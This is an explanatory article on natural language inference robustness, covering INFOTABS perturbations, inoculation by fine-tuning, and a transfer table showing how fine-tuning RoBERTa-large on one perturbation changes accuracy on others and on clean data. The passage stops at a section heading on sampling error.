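# Training language models on one input perturbation: effects on other perturbations in natural language inference

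## Natural language inference, input perturbations and inoculation by fine-tuning

In natural language inference (NLI), a program labels a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine which. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", contradicts "Nobody is on the pitch", and is neutral towards "The home team is winning". The premise and the first hypothesis are a pair from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) that *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) uses to introduce the task.

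Language models do well on standard NLI test sets but lose accuracy when the input changes slightly. A perturbation is a defined change of this kind, such as a typo, an added "not", a different number or place name, or a rewording. Further training on examples of one perturbation usually fixes the weakness it exposed. The effect of that training on accuracy on other perturbations, or on unaltered text, is much less clear. Larger models still have the underlying problem. For example, *Brittlebench* (2026), a robustness benchmark, reports that word-level changes reduce Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as they reduce that of open-weight models.

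### Fine-tuning and the habits it teaches

Most of the models in this literature are encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of unlabelled text, typically by predicting masked words. In fine-tuning, developers add a small classifier with one output per label and continue training on labelled examples. For NLI, the model takes in the premise and hypothesis together, the classifier produces a probability for each of the three labels, and training adjusts the weights to make the right label more probable. A common source of labelled pairs is MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs from many genres of text. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) found in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* that RoBERTa reaches 90.0% on the MultiNLI development set.

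Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, and many of them used "not" or "never" when asked for a false statement. A model can then learn to associate "not" with contradiction. This is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Fine-tuning reinforces shortcuts as readily as reasoning if they work on the training data. The effect also appears in newer models. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples raised its SNLI accuracy from 85.02% to 92.47% but lowered its accuracy on more challenging NLI datasets.

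### INFOTABS and its three test sets

The central perturbation experiments use an unusual NLI dataset, *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), in which each premise is a table. Its creators took 2,540 info-boxes, the fact tables that accompany Wikipedia articles, and paid crowdworkers to write true, false and undecidable sentences about them, which produced 23,738 table-sentence pairs. For example, the table for dressage, an equestrian sport, entails "Dressage was introduced in the Olympic games in 1912" because one row gives that year. It contradicts "FEI governs dressage only in the U.S." because it lists the FEI, the sport's international federation, as the governing body of a sport practised worldwide. An encoder expects running text, so researchers first convert the table to text, for example with one template sentence per row.

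The training set has 16,538 pairs, and each of the three test sets has 1,800. Alpha-1 is the ordinary test set, with tables and hypotheses much like those in training. Alpha-2 is adversarial. Expert annotators turned entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments by changing as few words as they could, about 2.2 per sentence on average, and left the neutral hypotheses alone. For example, changing "released in the 21st century" to "released before the 21st century" flips the label. Alpha-3 is out of domain, with tables on subjects that never occur in training, such as diseases and festivals.

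Accuracy on the three sets, in per cent:

| Test set | Humans | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large with randomly swapped tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-1 | 84.04 | 74.88 | 65.11 |
| Alpha-2 | 83.88 | 65.55 | 52.55 |
| Alpha-3 | 79.33 | 64.94 | 50.21 |

In the last column, the model sees the wrong table but still gets 65% on alpha-1, compared with 33% for guessing. This is because the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the label. A good part of the ordinary 75% may therefore rest on shortcuts, and further training can disrupt shortcuts as well as skills. Accuracy on unperturbed test data such as these sets is called clean accuracy.

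### Five perturbations, two kinds of correct response

*Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training* (Shankarampeta, Gupta and Zhang, 2022) perturbs INFOTABS hypotheses and leaves the tables unchanged. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) uses five of these perturbations and illustrates them with a table about the comic series *Case Closed*.

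| Perturbation | Original hypothesis | Perturbed hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Takahiro Arai wrote 'Case Closed' comic series. | Takahiro Arai wotte 'Case Closed' comci series. | Stays entailment |
| Paraphrase | 'Case Closed' became the anime Detective Conan. | Detective Conan is 'Case Closed' anime version. | Stays neutral |
| Negation | 'Case Closed' is a long-term comic series. | 'Case Closed' isn't a long-term comic series. | Entailment becomes contradiction |
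| Number | 'Case Closed' has run over 5 years. | 'Case Closed' has run over 10 years. | Entailment becomes contradiction |
| Location | Shogakukan Asia published 'Case Closed' (Eng). | Shogakukan UK published 'Case Closed' (Eng). | Entailment becomes contradiction |

Character changes and paraphrases are label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. Negation, number and location changes are label-changing, meaning that they can but do not always alter the correct answer. Under the rules that Shankarampeta and colleagues applied, changing a number or location turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one, while contradicted and neutral hypotheses keep their labels. Negation also turns entailment into contradiction and leaves neutral hypotheses neutral.

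These are rules of thumb. A 46-minute album is shorter than both 50 and 60 minutes, so changing the number need not make a true statement false, and negating a false statement often produces a true one. It therefore matters that people checked the perturbed examples. RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on INFOTABS scored 76.56% on alpha-1. On the perturbed examples, it scored 70.56% for paraphrases, 67.6% for changed locations, 63.05% for character errors, 56.1% for changed numbers and 53.7% for negations.

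A typo such as "wotte" should not change a model's answer, but a negation such as "isn't" usually should. A model that ignored all small edits would handle typos but fail on negations, while one that treated every edit as a sign of contradiction would do the reverse. Training a model on one kind of perturbation could therefore make it worse on the other.

Stability under perturbation is also not good in itself. Fine-tuned encoders keep much of their NLI accuracy on inputs with every noun removed or the words shuffled, although these changes should make the task nearly impossible. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) revisited those experiments with eight large language models alongside the encoders. They attributed this robustness on familiar benchmarks to shortcuts in the datasets, and found no link between a model's earlier exposure to a benchmark and its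 robustness on it.

### The stress tests of 2018

The practice of probing NLI models one weakness at a time predates INFOTABS. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, went through the errors of the best sentence-encoding model then available for MultiNLI and sorted them by apparent cause. They then built six challenge sets, each aimed at a single weakness:

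- Word overlap: add "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Negation: add "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Length mismatch: add "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise.
- Spelling errors: swap two neighbouring letters in one word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.
- Antonymy: replace a word in a sentence with its opposite and pair the new sentence with the old one. The label is always contradiction.
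- Numerical reasoning: take sentences from algebra word problems and alter the quantities, often with "more than" or "less than" in front, to produce all three labels.

The first three add a statement *T* that is true in every possible world to a premise or a hypothesis. This cannot change the relation between the two, because "*h* and *T*" is true exactly when *h* is true. People coped reasonably well with the odd sentences, and on the word-overlap set annotators' labels agreed with the intended ones 91% of the time.

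In the stress tests, "negation" means a distraction that doesn't change the label and that a model should ignore, while in INFOTABS it means an edit that reverses the meaning of the hypothesis. Confusing the two would invalidate any comparison between the collections.

The model whose errors had inspired the tests scored 74.2% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but only 51.1% on spelling errors, 47.2% on word overlap, 39.5% on negation and 21.2% on numerical reasoning, which is below chance. *ESNLIR* (2025), a Spanish NLI dataset, includes translated versions of four of the six tests.

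### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on a challenge set has at least two possible explanations. The model may be unable to handle the phenomenon being tested, or its training data may have lacked examples that required it to. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish between these, named by analogy with exposing a patient to a small dose of a pathogen. (In alignment research, "inoculation" now also refers to training meant to suppress misaligned behaviour, as in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026).) The procedure has three steps.

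1. Train a model on the original data. Measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set, and call the difference the performance gap.
2. Continue training the same model on a small number of challenge examples, at most 1,000 in these experiments. Stop once accuracy on the original development set has gone five epochs, or passes through the training examples, without improving.
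3. Measure both accuracies again.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the gap closes and clean accuracy holds, the challenge set revealed a lack of variety in the original training data, which a little fine-tuning on challenge examples was enough to correct. If neither accuracy changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If clean accuracy falls, whatever happens on the challenge set, the two datasets conflict in some way. The balance of labels may differ, or one dataset may contain a shortcut that gives wrong answers on the other. Results can also fall between these outcomes.

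Liu and colleagues stopped fine-tuning according to performance on the original development set, which gives some protection against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on something new. But for each amount of challenge data, they reported challenge accuracy at the learning rate that made it highest, which tends to overstate how much fine-tuning improves it.

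They ran the procedure on five of the six stress tests with two pre-BERT models trained on MultiNLI, ESIM and the decomposable attention model. On word overlap and negation, 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap, and clean accuracy stayed high. A model could hardly learn the semantics of negation from so few examples, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, but it could far more easily learn to ignore a fixed tautology.

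Fine-tuning on spelling errors closed little of the gap for either model, and giving ESIM access to individual characters made little difference. Fine-tuning on length mismatch did not close much of the gap either, although ESIM had only 2.5 points to recover.

Numerical reasoning gave the most instructive result. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and the decomposable attention model after 750, and both lost a substantial amount of clean accuracy. Nobody should believe that ESIM had learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues did not. They found that three rules, which never look at a quantity, label 82% of the 7,596 examples correctly:

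- If "more than" and "less than" occur in neither sentence, answer contradiction. This covers 1,235 examples and is right on all of them.
- If either phrase occurs in the hypothesis, answer neutral. This covers 2,664 examples and is right on 2,532.
- Otherwise the phrase is in the premise, and the answer is entailment. This covers 3,697 examples and is right on 2,466.

(Under Naik and colleagues' construction rules, the phrase should appear in the premise of neutral pairs and in the hypothesis of entailed pairs, so one of the two accounts seems to have the columns reversed. The shortcut works equally well either way.) The rules may also explain why clean accuracy fell. Naik and colleagues had noticed that MultiNLI's crowdworkers often used "more than" and "less than" to write contradictions, so a model that has learned to treat those phrases as signs of neutrality or entailment will misclassify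 some pairs it used to get right.

Liu and colleagues also warn that when nearly every example in a challenge set has the same label, a model can score well by always giving that label, but its clean accuracy will fall sharply. They left antonymy out of the main analysis for this reason.

These findings are from 2019 models. When Aspillaga and colleagues ran the stress tests on pre-trained encoders a year later, without inoculation, the pattern largely reversed. RoBERTa lost fewer than five points to spelling errors, falling from 90.0% to 85.3%, so it mostly lacked the weakness that inoculation could not fix in ESIM. But the tautologies that ESIM learned to disregard after 100 examples still reduced RoBERTa to 64.3% on word overlap and 59.0% on negation. How easily a weakness can be repaired depends on the model as much as on the perturbation.

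### How to read a transfer table

Liu and colleagues tested each inoculated NLI model on the challenge set its inoculation examples came from and on the original data. They did not test how a model inoculated on negation handled misspelt words. Naik and colleagues had tested a narrower kind of transfer the year before. They added the "false is not true" distraction to a copy of every MultiNLI training example and retrained a simple recurrent model on both versions. Its accuracy on that distraction rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, almost level with its clean accuracy, but it scored 49.0% on a new tautology, "green is not red". If the improvement did not carry over from one tautology to another, there was little reason to assume that it would carry over from typos to paraphrases.

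Gupta, Pandya and colleagues put that question directly, and the instrument for answering it is a transfer table. Start from one baseline model. Inoculate separate copies of it, each on a single challenge set, to get a collection of specialist models. Then test every specialist on every perturbation and on clean data. Each row of the table shows what a specialist was trained on, and each column shows what it was tested on. Here is a corner of their table for RoBERTa-large, with accuracy in per cent:

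| Trained on | Alpha-1 (clean) | Character | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no inoculation | 72.72 | 57.30 | 46.90 |
| Character | 75.28 | 59.20 | 43.70 |
| Negation | 66.94 | 52.80 | 71.90 |

The raw accuracies mean little until the baseline in the same column is subtracted. The effect of training on perturbation *i* and testing on perturbation *j* is *A*ᵢ(*j*) − *A*₀(*j*), where *A*ᵢ(*j*) is the accuracy on *j* of the specialist trained on *i*, and *A*₀(*j*) is the baseline's accuracy on *j*. On the table's diagonal, where *i* = *j*, this difference is the repair that Liu and colleagues measured. Off the diagonal, it is cross-perturbation transfer, which is positive if the training helped and negative if it did harm.

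The model trained on negation gained 25.0 points on negation, but lost 4.5 on character errors and 5.78 on clean data. Each row of the table shows how one kind of training affected everything else, and each column shows which kinds of training helped or hurt on one perturbation. The table need not be symmetrical, since training on character errors lowered the negation score by 3.2 points rather than 4.5. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues tested five perturbations and filled in all twenty cells off the diagonal.

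## Fine-tuning on one perturbation and testing on all five

To build the full transfer table, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on INFOTABS as the baseline, then fine-tuned it into five specialist models, each on 500 further examples of a different perturbation. They measured accuracy on unperturbed examples with all three INFOTABS test sets, and presented the results at EMNLP in November 2024.

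### Building the challenge sets

The methods for perturbing the hypotheses come from Shankarampeta and colleagues, who automated most of them. For character errors, a program picks words at random and inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters, so that "Peter Henderson produces only rock albums" might become "Pter Henderson produces onl rock abus". For locations, one program finds the countries, cities and nationalities in a sentence, and another replaces them with entries of the same kind from a dictionary. Numbers are replaced with random numbers, which are sometimes absurd, as when "29 March 1978" becomes "29 March 346". The paraphrases came partly from people and partly from Pegasus, a text-generating model.

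That collection had only 837 examples with changed numbers and 1,229 with changed locations. Gupta and colleagues wanted up to 1,500 examples of each perturbation, so they extended the collection with similar tools and manual edits. They kept only hypotheses to which the perturbation applied, so a hypothesis had to mention a location to be used for location changes.

Where they had more than 1,500 candidates, they used a determinantal point process to pick a varied selection. This method gives each possible subset a probability proportional to the determinant of its matrix of pairwise similarities. For two sentences that each have similarity 1 to themselves and *s* to each other, the determinant is 1 − *s*². This is close to zero for near-duplicates, so the method rarely picks both.

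Each perturbation then had 500 examples for training and 1,000 for testing, with no overlap. (The paper's appendix gives these sizes the other way round, but 57.3% of 500 examples would be 286.5, so the main text is almost certainly right.)

The automatic labels are less reliable for some perturbations than for others. Shankarampeta and colleagues asked a person to label 100 examples from each of their sets. The person agreed with the automatic label on 99 of the character errors, 93 of the negations and 89 of the paraphrases, but on only 81 of the changed numbers and 79 of the changed locations. The lower agreement on locations may come from the rule that turns an entailed statement into a contradiction when its location is changed. In one of their examples, a statement about the album *Breakfast in America* becomes a statement about "Breakfast in Wales". The right label is neutral, because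 the table contains nothing about an album of that name.

The five test sets also contain different sentences, so a lower baseline score on character errors than on locations could partly reflect harder sentences as well as the typos. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, because all six models answer the same 1,000 questions.

### Training the specialists

Gupta and colleagues trained the baseline for ten epochs on INFOTABS at a learning rate of 0.00001. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights.) They gave the model only the eight table rows most relevant to each hypothesis.

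The researchers raised the learning rate to 0.00003 for the specialist models after trying seven rates on single-set inoculation with 100, 300 and 500 examples. Because they chose the rate this way, the gains on the trained perturbation may be slightly overstated. The 500 examples are 3% of the 16,538 pairs in the original training set.

### The full transfer table

Accuracy in per cent, with each specialist's own perturbation in bold:

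| Trained on | Alpha-1 | Alpha-2 | Alpha-3 | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.72 | 64.83 | 62.33 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Character | 75.28 | 63.83 | 63.33 | **59.2** | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.94 | 64.56 | 58.06 | 52.8 | **71.9** | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Number | 62.06 | 60.83 | 52.50 | 47.3 | 49.6 | **85.4** | 83.0 | 57.6 |
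| Location | 55.78 | 58.67 | 49.67 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | **86.1** | 53.5 |
| Paraphrase | 73.56 | 62.61 | 60.44 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | **66.8** |

(The project page of Gupta and colleagues prints 69.60 for the number specialist on negation. The paper has 49.60, and the difference matters, because the web figure would turn a gain of 2.7 points into one of 22.7.)

Subtracting the baseline row from each of the others gives the changes in percentage points:

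| Trained on | Alpha-1 | Alpha-2 | Alpha-3 | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +2.56 | −1.00 | +1.00 | **+1.9** | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.2 | +1.2 |
| Negation | −5.78 | −0.27 | −4.27 | −4.5 | **+25.0** | +2.4 | −0.5 | −4.7 |
| Number | −10.66 | −4.00 | −9.83 | −10.0 | +2.7 | **+18.2** | +12.8 | −9.5 |
| Location | −16.94 | −6.16 | −12.66 | −9.9 | +7.0 | +17.4 | **+15.9** | −13.6 |
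| Paraphrase | +0.84 | −2.22 | −1.89 | +1.0 | −6.1 | +3.1 | −2.4 | **−0.3** |

### Gains on the trained perturbation

The specialists gained an average of 12.1 points on their own perturbations, but the gains varied widely. The three trained on label-changing perturbations gained 25.0, 18.2 and 15.9 points. Of the two trained on label-preserving perturbations, one gained 1.9 points and the other lost 0.3.

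Negation looks like a successful repair. The baseline scored 25.8 points lower on negations than on alpha-1, and inoculation recovered 25.0 of them.

The number and location results are odder. The baseline was only 5.5 points less accurate on changed numbers than on alpha-1, and 2.5 points less accurate on changed locations, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. Yet the specialists reached 85.4% and 86.1%, well above the baseline's accuracy on alpha-1 and slightly above the 84% that people score there. If the labels in these sets are wrong about as often as the human check of the earlier collection suggests, someone who always gave the right answer would score only about 80%. The specialists may therefore have learned the rule that generated the labels, including its mistakes. This is a conjecture, since Gupta and colleagues had edited the sets by hand and the check covered only 100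 examples of each kind.

Training on character errors recovered 1.9 points of a 15.4-point gap. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that training on spelling errors did little to close the gap for ESIM, a much weaker model.

Training on paraphrases didn't improve accuracy on paraphrases. The paraphrase specialist got three fewer of the 1,000 questions right than the baseline did, and the character specialist beat it by 1.5 points. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an unchanged challenge score with steady clean accuracy indicates a weakness in the model. But another 500 examples may simply have added little, because a paraphrased hypothesis is an ordinary sentence with an ordinary label, and the baseline had already trained on 16,538 of those. Gupta and colleagues didn't report RoBERTa's accuracy on the same sentences before paraphrasing, so it isn't clear how much of the 5.6-point gap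 the rewording caused.

### Transfer to the other perturbations

Scores rise in 8 of the 20 off-diagonal cells and fall in 12. The rises add up to 47.6 points and the falls to 71.5, so the mean effect is (47.6 − 71.5) / 20 = −1.2 points. The two cells that link numbers and locations account for 17.4 + 12.8 = 30.2 points of the rises. The mean effect in the other 18 cells is (17.4 − 71.5) / 18 = −3.0 points.

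It would be a mistake to conclude that training on one perturbation has little effect on the others. The small average comes from large effects that cancel out, and they cancel in an orderly way. Split the perturbations into label-preserving (character and paraphrase) and label-changing (the other three), and take the mean of the off-diagonal cells in each combination:

| Trained on | Tested on label-preserving | Tested on label-changing |
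|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | +1.1 (2 cells) | −2.6 (6 cells) |
| Label-changing | −8.7 (6 cells) | +7.0 (6 cells) |

Scores rise in 7 of the 8 cells within a group, with a fall of half a point on locations after negation training. Between the groups, they fall in 11 of the 12 cells, with a rise of 3.1 points on numbers after paraphrase training. So in this experiment, whether training on one perturbation raises or lowers the score on another depends almost entirely on whether the two call for the same kind of response.

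This pattern is roughly what one would expect if training on label-changing edits makes a model more likely to answer "contradiction" to any odd-looking hypothesis, including misspelt and reworded ones. However, the groups' training sets also differ in their mix of labels, and that difference alone could produce much of the pattern.

The models fine-tuned on changed numbers and on changed locations are nearly interchangeable. Location training improved performance on changed numbers by 17.4 points, compared with 18.2 for number training, even though it involved no deliberate changes to numbers. Number training improved performance on changed locations by 12.8 points, compared with 15.9 for location training. Both edits replace one checkable detail with a random alternative.

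The specialists seem to have learned something about which answers were usually right in the challenge sets, rather than become better at comparing details with the table. Better comparison should also have improved their performance on alpha-2, where experts had changed a word or two to reverse the label. Both specialists got worse on it, the number specialist by 4.0 points and the location specialist by 6.2.

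Negation is only loosely related to these two perturbations. The specialist trained on 500 negated sentences gained more on its own perturbation than any other specialist did on theirs, but it gained 2.4 points on numbers and nothing on locations.

Gupta and colleagues summarise their table as showing a positive correlation between character and paraphrase, another between number and location, and a negative correlation between negation and everything else. The table supports the first two claims but not the third. Accuracy rises in three of the eight cells that link negation to another perturbation, including those for number and location training tested on negations. Negation does conflict with character errors and paraphrases, where accuracy falls in all four cells, by 3.2 to 6.1 points. Elsewhere, the paper also describes number and location as positively correlated with character and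 paraphrase, but in the table, training on number or location lowers accuracy on those two by 9.5 to 13.6 points.

"Correlation" is also a misleading word here, because a correlation is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't. Location training raises negation accuracy by 7.0 points, while negation training lowers location accuracy by half a point. Paraphrase training raises number accuracy by 3.1 points, but number training lowers paraphrase accuracy by 9.5. The effects can differ greatly in size even when they have the same sign. Location training lowers paraphrase accuracy by 13.6 points, whereas paraphrase training lowers location accuracy by 2.4.

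A developer choosing a training set from such a table can't infer from the fact that training on negation doesn't help with locations that training on locations doesn't help with negation. The developer has to run both experiments.

On perturbations a model wasn't trained on, the average change in accuracy depended more on the test perturbation than on the training one. No specialist's average over its four untrained perturbations changed by more than 2.3 points. But when models were trained on other perturbations, paraphrase accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points and character accuracy by 5.9, while number accuracy rose by 5.0. Paraphrases and character changes (typos) also showed the smallest gains when models were trained on them directly.

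### What happened to clean accuracy

Each clean set has 200 tables with nine hypotheses each, three per label, so a specialist that predicts one label too often will do badly on it.

Location training reduced accuracy on alpha-1 the most, from 72.72% to 55.78%, or 305 more wrong answers out of 1,800. Number training reduced it by 10.66 points and negation training by 5.78. Of the three, negation training had the smallest loss on clean data even though it had the largest gain on its own perturbation.

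Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common the perturbation is. Suppose a fraction *p* of inputs resembles the challenge set and the rest resemble alpha-1. The specialist beats the baseline if *p* × gain is greater than (1 − *p*) × loss, so *p* must exceed loss / (gain + loss). This threshold is 5.78 / (25.0 + 5.78), or 19%, for negation, 37% for numbers and 52% for locations. A location specialist is therefore worse than the model it came from unless more than half of its inputs contain swapped place names, which is the case in few real applications.

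All three of these specialists lost less on alpha-2 than on alpha-1. For the location specialist, the adversarial alpha-2 set became easier than alpha-1, at 58.67% against 55.78%. One possible reason is that the training disrupted shortcuts in the wording of hypotheses, which help more on alpha-1 than on alpha-2. Alpha-3 doesn't fit this explanation well. In the INFOTABS paper, RoBERTa did about as badly on alpha-3 as on alpha-2 when given the wrong tables, which suggests that shortcuts help about equally on both. But each of the three specialists lost at least twice as much on alpha-3 as on alpha-2.

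Fine-tuning on either of the two label-preserving perturbations did little harm. Character training raised the score on alpha-1 by 2.56 points and on alpha-3 by 1.00, and lowered it on alpha-2 by 1.00. Paraphrase training raised the alpha-1 score by 0.84 points and lowered the other two by about 2 points each.

Character training may simply have made up for a weak first round of training, so its result may not show that practice with typos makes a model better at inference in general. Shankarampeta and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same data, also with eight rows per table, and reported an average of 75.61% on alpha-1 over several runs without any inoculation. The baseline here started almost 3 points lower, and character training raised it to 75.28%.

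The source of the training examples is also somewhat uncertain. Gupta and colleagues say they came from the INFOTABS training set, but the perturbed examples they built on came from the development set and alpha-1. If the 500 training examples included misspelt alpha-1 hypotheses with their labels, part of the gain on alpha-1 would come from memorization. The same overlap would exaggerate the losses of the number and location specialists, because they would have learned the opposite label for sentences almost identical to those in the test.

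### Which conclusions the design supports

All five specialists started from the same weights and trained on the same number of examples at the same learning rate, and the models in each column answered the same questions. The added training therefore caused the changes. Comparing separately built models couldn't establish this, because they would differ in many other ways.

It is harder to tell which part of the training was responsible. The table lacks the natural control, a sixth model trained on 500 more ordinary INFOTABS pairs. Comparing specialists with each other partly makes up for this. Accuracy on character errors was 58.3% after paraphrase training and 47.4% after location training. Both models had seen 500 extra examples, so the amount of extra training can't explain the 10.9-point difference. But the two sets of examples differed in their sentences and labels as well as in the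 kind of edit, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

It is also unclear how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. Gupta and colleagues averaged their later experiments with mixed training sets over five random seeds, but they mention no repeats for the specialists. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), an earlier paper on INFOTABS, checked the stability of its results with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on five different selections of the data. A loss of 17 points would very probably appear again in a repeat, but the half-point fall on locations after negation training and several of the other small changes might not.

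The experiment also covers only one encoder and one dataset, INFOTABS, whose use of tables could affect transfer. A single table row can often refute either a wrong number or a wrong place in a hypothesis, which may make these two perturbations more alike than they would be in running text.

In the second round, the specialists trained only on perturbed examples. Mixing in ordinary INFOTABS pairs is the obvious protection against catastrophic forgetting, and the entailed pairs among them would also discourage a drift towards answering "contradiction". Inoculation without this protection lowered scores on alpha-1 by 6 to 17 points, and some of that loss may have been avoidable.

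## Label balance, shortcuts and sampling error in these tests

A model can score higher on a challenge set without getting better at the task. Suppose most of the examples with changed numbers or locations are labeled "contradiction". Training on either set would then teach RoBERTa to answer "contradiction" more often, which would raise its scores on both sets and lower them on ordinary data, where only a third of the hypotheses are contradictions. The largest effects in the transfer table would come from the labels, and the model might have learned nothing about numbers or places. Similarly, in the 2019 inoculation experiments, a pattern in the wording was enough to close the gap on numerical reasoning.

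### What the labels could explain

The labelling rules of Shankarampeta and colleagues give some support to this, because no example with a changed number or location can be labelled an entailment. If the original hypotheses were split evenly between the three labels, two-thirds of the altered ones would be contradictions and one-third would be neutral. Negating a false statement can produce an entailment, which might be why training on negation lowered the alpha-1 score by less than 6 points, while training on locations lowered it by almost 17.

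The label explanation is an untested hypothesis, because nobody has shown that the sets look like this. Gupta and colleagues print examples of changed numbers and locations that are contradictions, but they chose these to show a label changing, so the examples don't indicate how common each label is. They don't state the label counts for the sets on which RoBERTa trained, and their manual edits could have added some entailments. They did balance the labels in two other sets, one with 300 examples for fine-tuning large language models and a small test set with swapped words. The confusion graphs in their appendix show how often a model gave each answer to examples of each true label. The graphs cover GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa models trained on several perturbations, but not the five specialists.

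Some of the scores are consistent with specialists rarely or never answering "entailment". Alpha-1 has equal numbers of each label, so a model that never answered "entailment" could score at most 66.7%. The location specialist scored 55.78% and the number specialist 62.06%. If the location specialist never answered "entailment", it would have needed to be right on 84% (55.78 / 66.67) of the other hypotheses, which is close to the 86.1% it scored on its own test set. The number specialist would have needed 93% (62.06 / 66.67), well above the 85.4% it scored on its own set, so it probably still recognised some entailments.

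Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-small without further training. It scored 59.6% on 300 original hypotheses and 71.0% on the same hypotheses with their locations changed. Changing numbers raised its score from 39.3% to 49.3%, whereas typos and negation lowered it. A random place name probably doesn't make a statement easier to check against a table, but a weak model that seldom answers "entailment" would score higher if the edits had turned entailments into contradictions. Larger models didn't show this effect. Flan-T5-XXL, for example, fell from 74.0% to 65.0% when the locations changed.

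A bias towards one answer can't fully explain the gains, though. If two-thirds of the examples were contradictions, always answering "contradiction" would score about 67%. The baseline already scored 67.2% on changed numbers and 70.2% on changed locations, and the specialists scored about 85%, so the specialists must also have learned to tell many of the contradictions from the neutral hypotheses. A model trained on character errors and changed numbers together gained 7.5 points on locations and lost less than 2 points on alpha-1, so the gain on locations doesn't always come with a large loss on clean data.

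### Controls that would separate labels from edits

The easiest check is to count the labels in the released data and tabulate each specialist's answers on alpha-1. If the location specialist's losses were spread evenly across the three labels, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

A stronger test would be to fine-tune a copy of the baseline, at the same learning rate, on 500 unaltered INFOTABS hypotheses with the same label proportions as the location set. If this model also improved on changed numbers and locations and lost about 17 points on alpha-1, the altered place names would have contributed little or nothing to the original results.

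The reverse control keeps the edits and balances the labels. It takes more work because someone has to write location changes that make false statements true, such as replacing a wrong country with the right one. A program that picks replacements at random from a dictionary will almost never produce such changes.

### Inoculation on altered hypotheses and counterfactual tables

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* nearly provides that reverse control, because its edits flip labels in both directions. The researchers changed names, numbers, dates, negations and quantifiers in INFOTABS hypotheses. Software made most of the edits, and an expert wrote the ones that turned contradictions into entailments.

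They also made counterfactual tables, whose contents are false in the real world. For example, they gave the album *Breakfast in America* the 125-minute length of the film *Bridesmaids* and moved the hypothesis about the film's running time with it, so the hypothesis kept its label. Three annotators changed tables by hand to make the label-flipping versions. Cross-checking gave those labels an accuracy of about 87% to 88%.

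The researchers then inoculated RoBERTa-large on 100, 200 or 300 examples of each type, and used accuracy on the ordinary development set to decide when to stop training. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Unaltered" refers to the original versions of the test examples.

| Inoculated on | Examples | Alpha-1 | Unaltered | Altered, same label | Altered, label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
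| Altered hypotheses | 0 | 74.88 | 68.94 | 69.56 | 51.48 |
| Altered hypotheses | 300 | 67.24 | 68.36 | 66.29 | 57.49 |
| Counterfactual tables | 0 | 74.88 | 71.99 | 69.65 | 44.01 |
| Counterfactual tables | 300 | 67.34 | 65.59 | 74.23 | 52.09 |

Accuracy on the label-flipped examples rose by 6.0 and 8.1 points, while accuracy on alpha-1 fell by about 7.5 points in both experiments. With altered hypotheses, the first 100 examples caused nearly all of the drop, lowering alpha-1 accuracy to 67.44%. Training on altered hypotheses also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on edits that kept the label. This resembles the conflict between label-preserving and label-changing edits in the transfer table, but here it appeared even though some of the flips produced entailments.

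The researchers suggest that RoBERTa had relied on shortcuts in the original data that fail on the challenge examples, and vice versa. But the labels are another possible explanation here too. Both experiments left out neutral hypotheses, because altering one with a predictable result often requires changing the table it is paired with. The extra training data therefore contained only entailments and contradictions, as did every column of the results table except alpha-1.

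This makes it possible to estimate accuracy on the neutral hypotheses, which make up a third of alpha-1. It would have been 3 × 74.88 − 2 × 68.94 = 86.8% before training on altered hypotheses and 3 × 67.24 − 2 × 68.36 = 65.0% afterwards. These figures are rough because the "unaltered" column covers only hypotheses that have an altered version. Still, accuracy on unaltered entailments and contradictions hardly changed, so almost all of the drop in clean accuracy was on hypotheses labelled neutral, the one label missing from the extra training.

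Results on the counterfactual tables are more mixed. By the same estimate, accuracy on neutral hypotheses fell from 80.7% to 70.8%, but accuracy on the other hypotheses fell too, by 6.4 points, so the missing label can account for only part of the loss.

### Which cells survive sampling error

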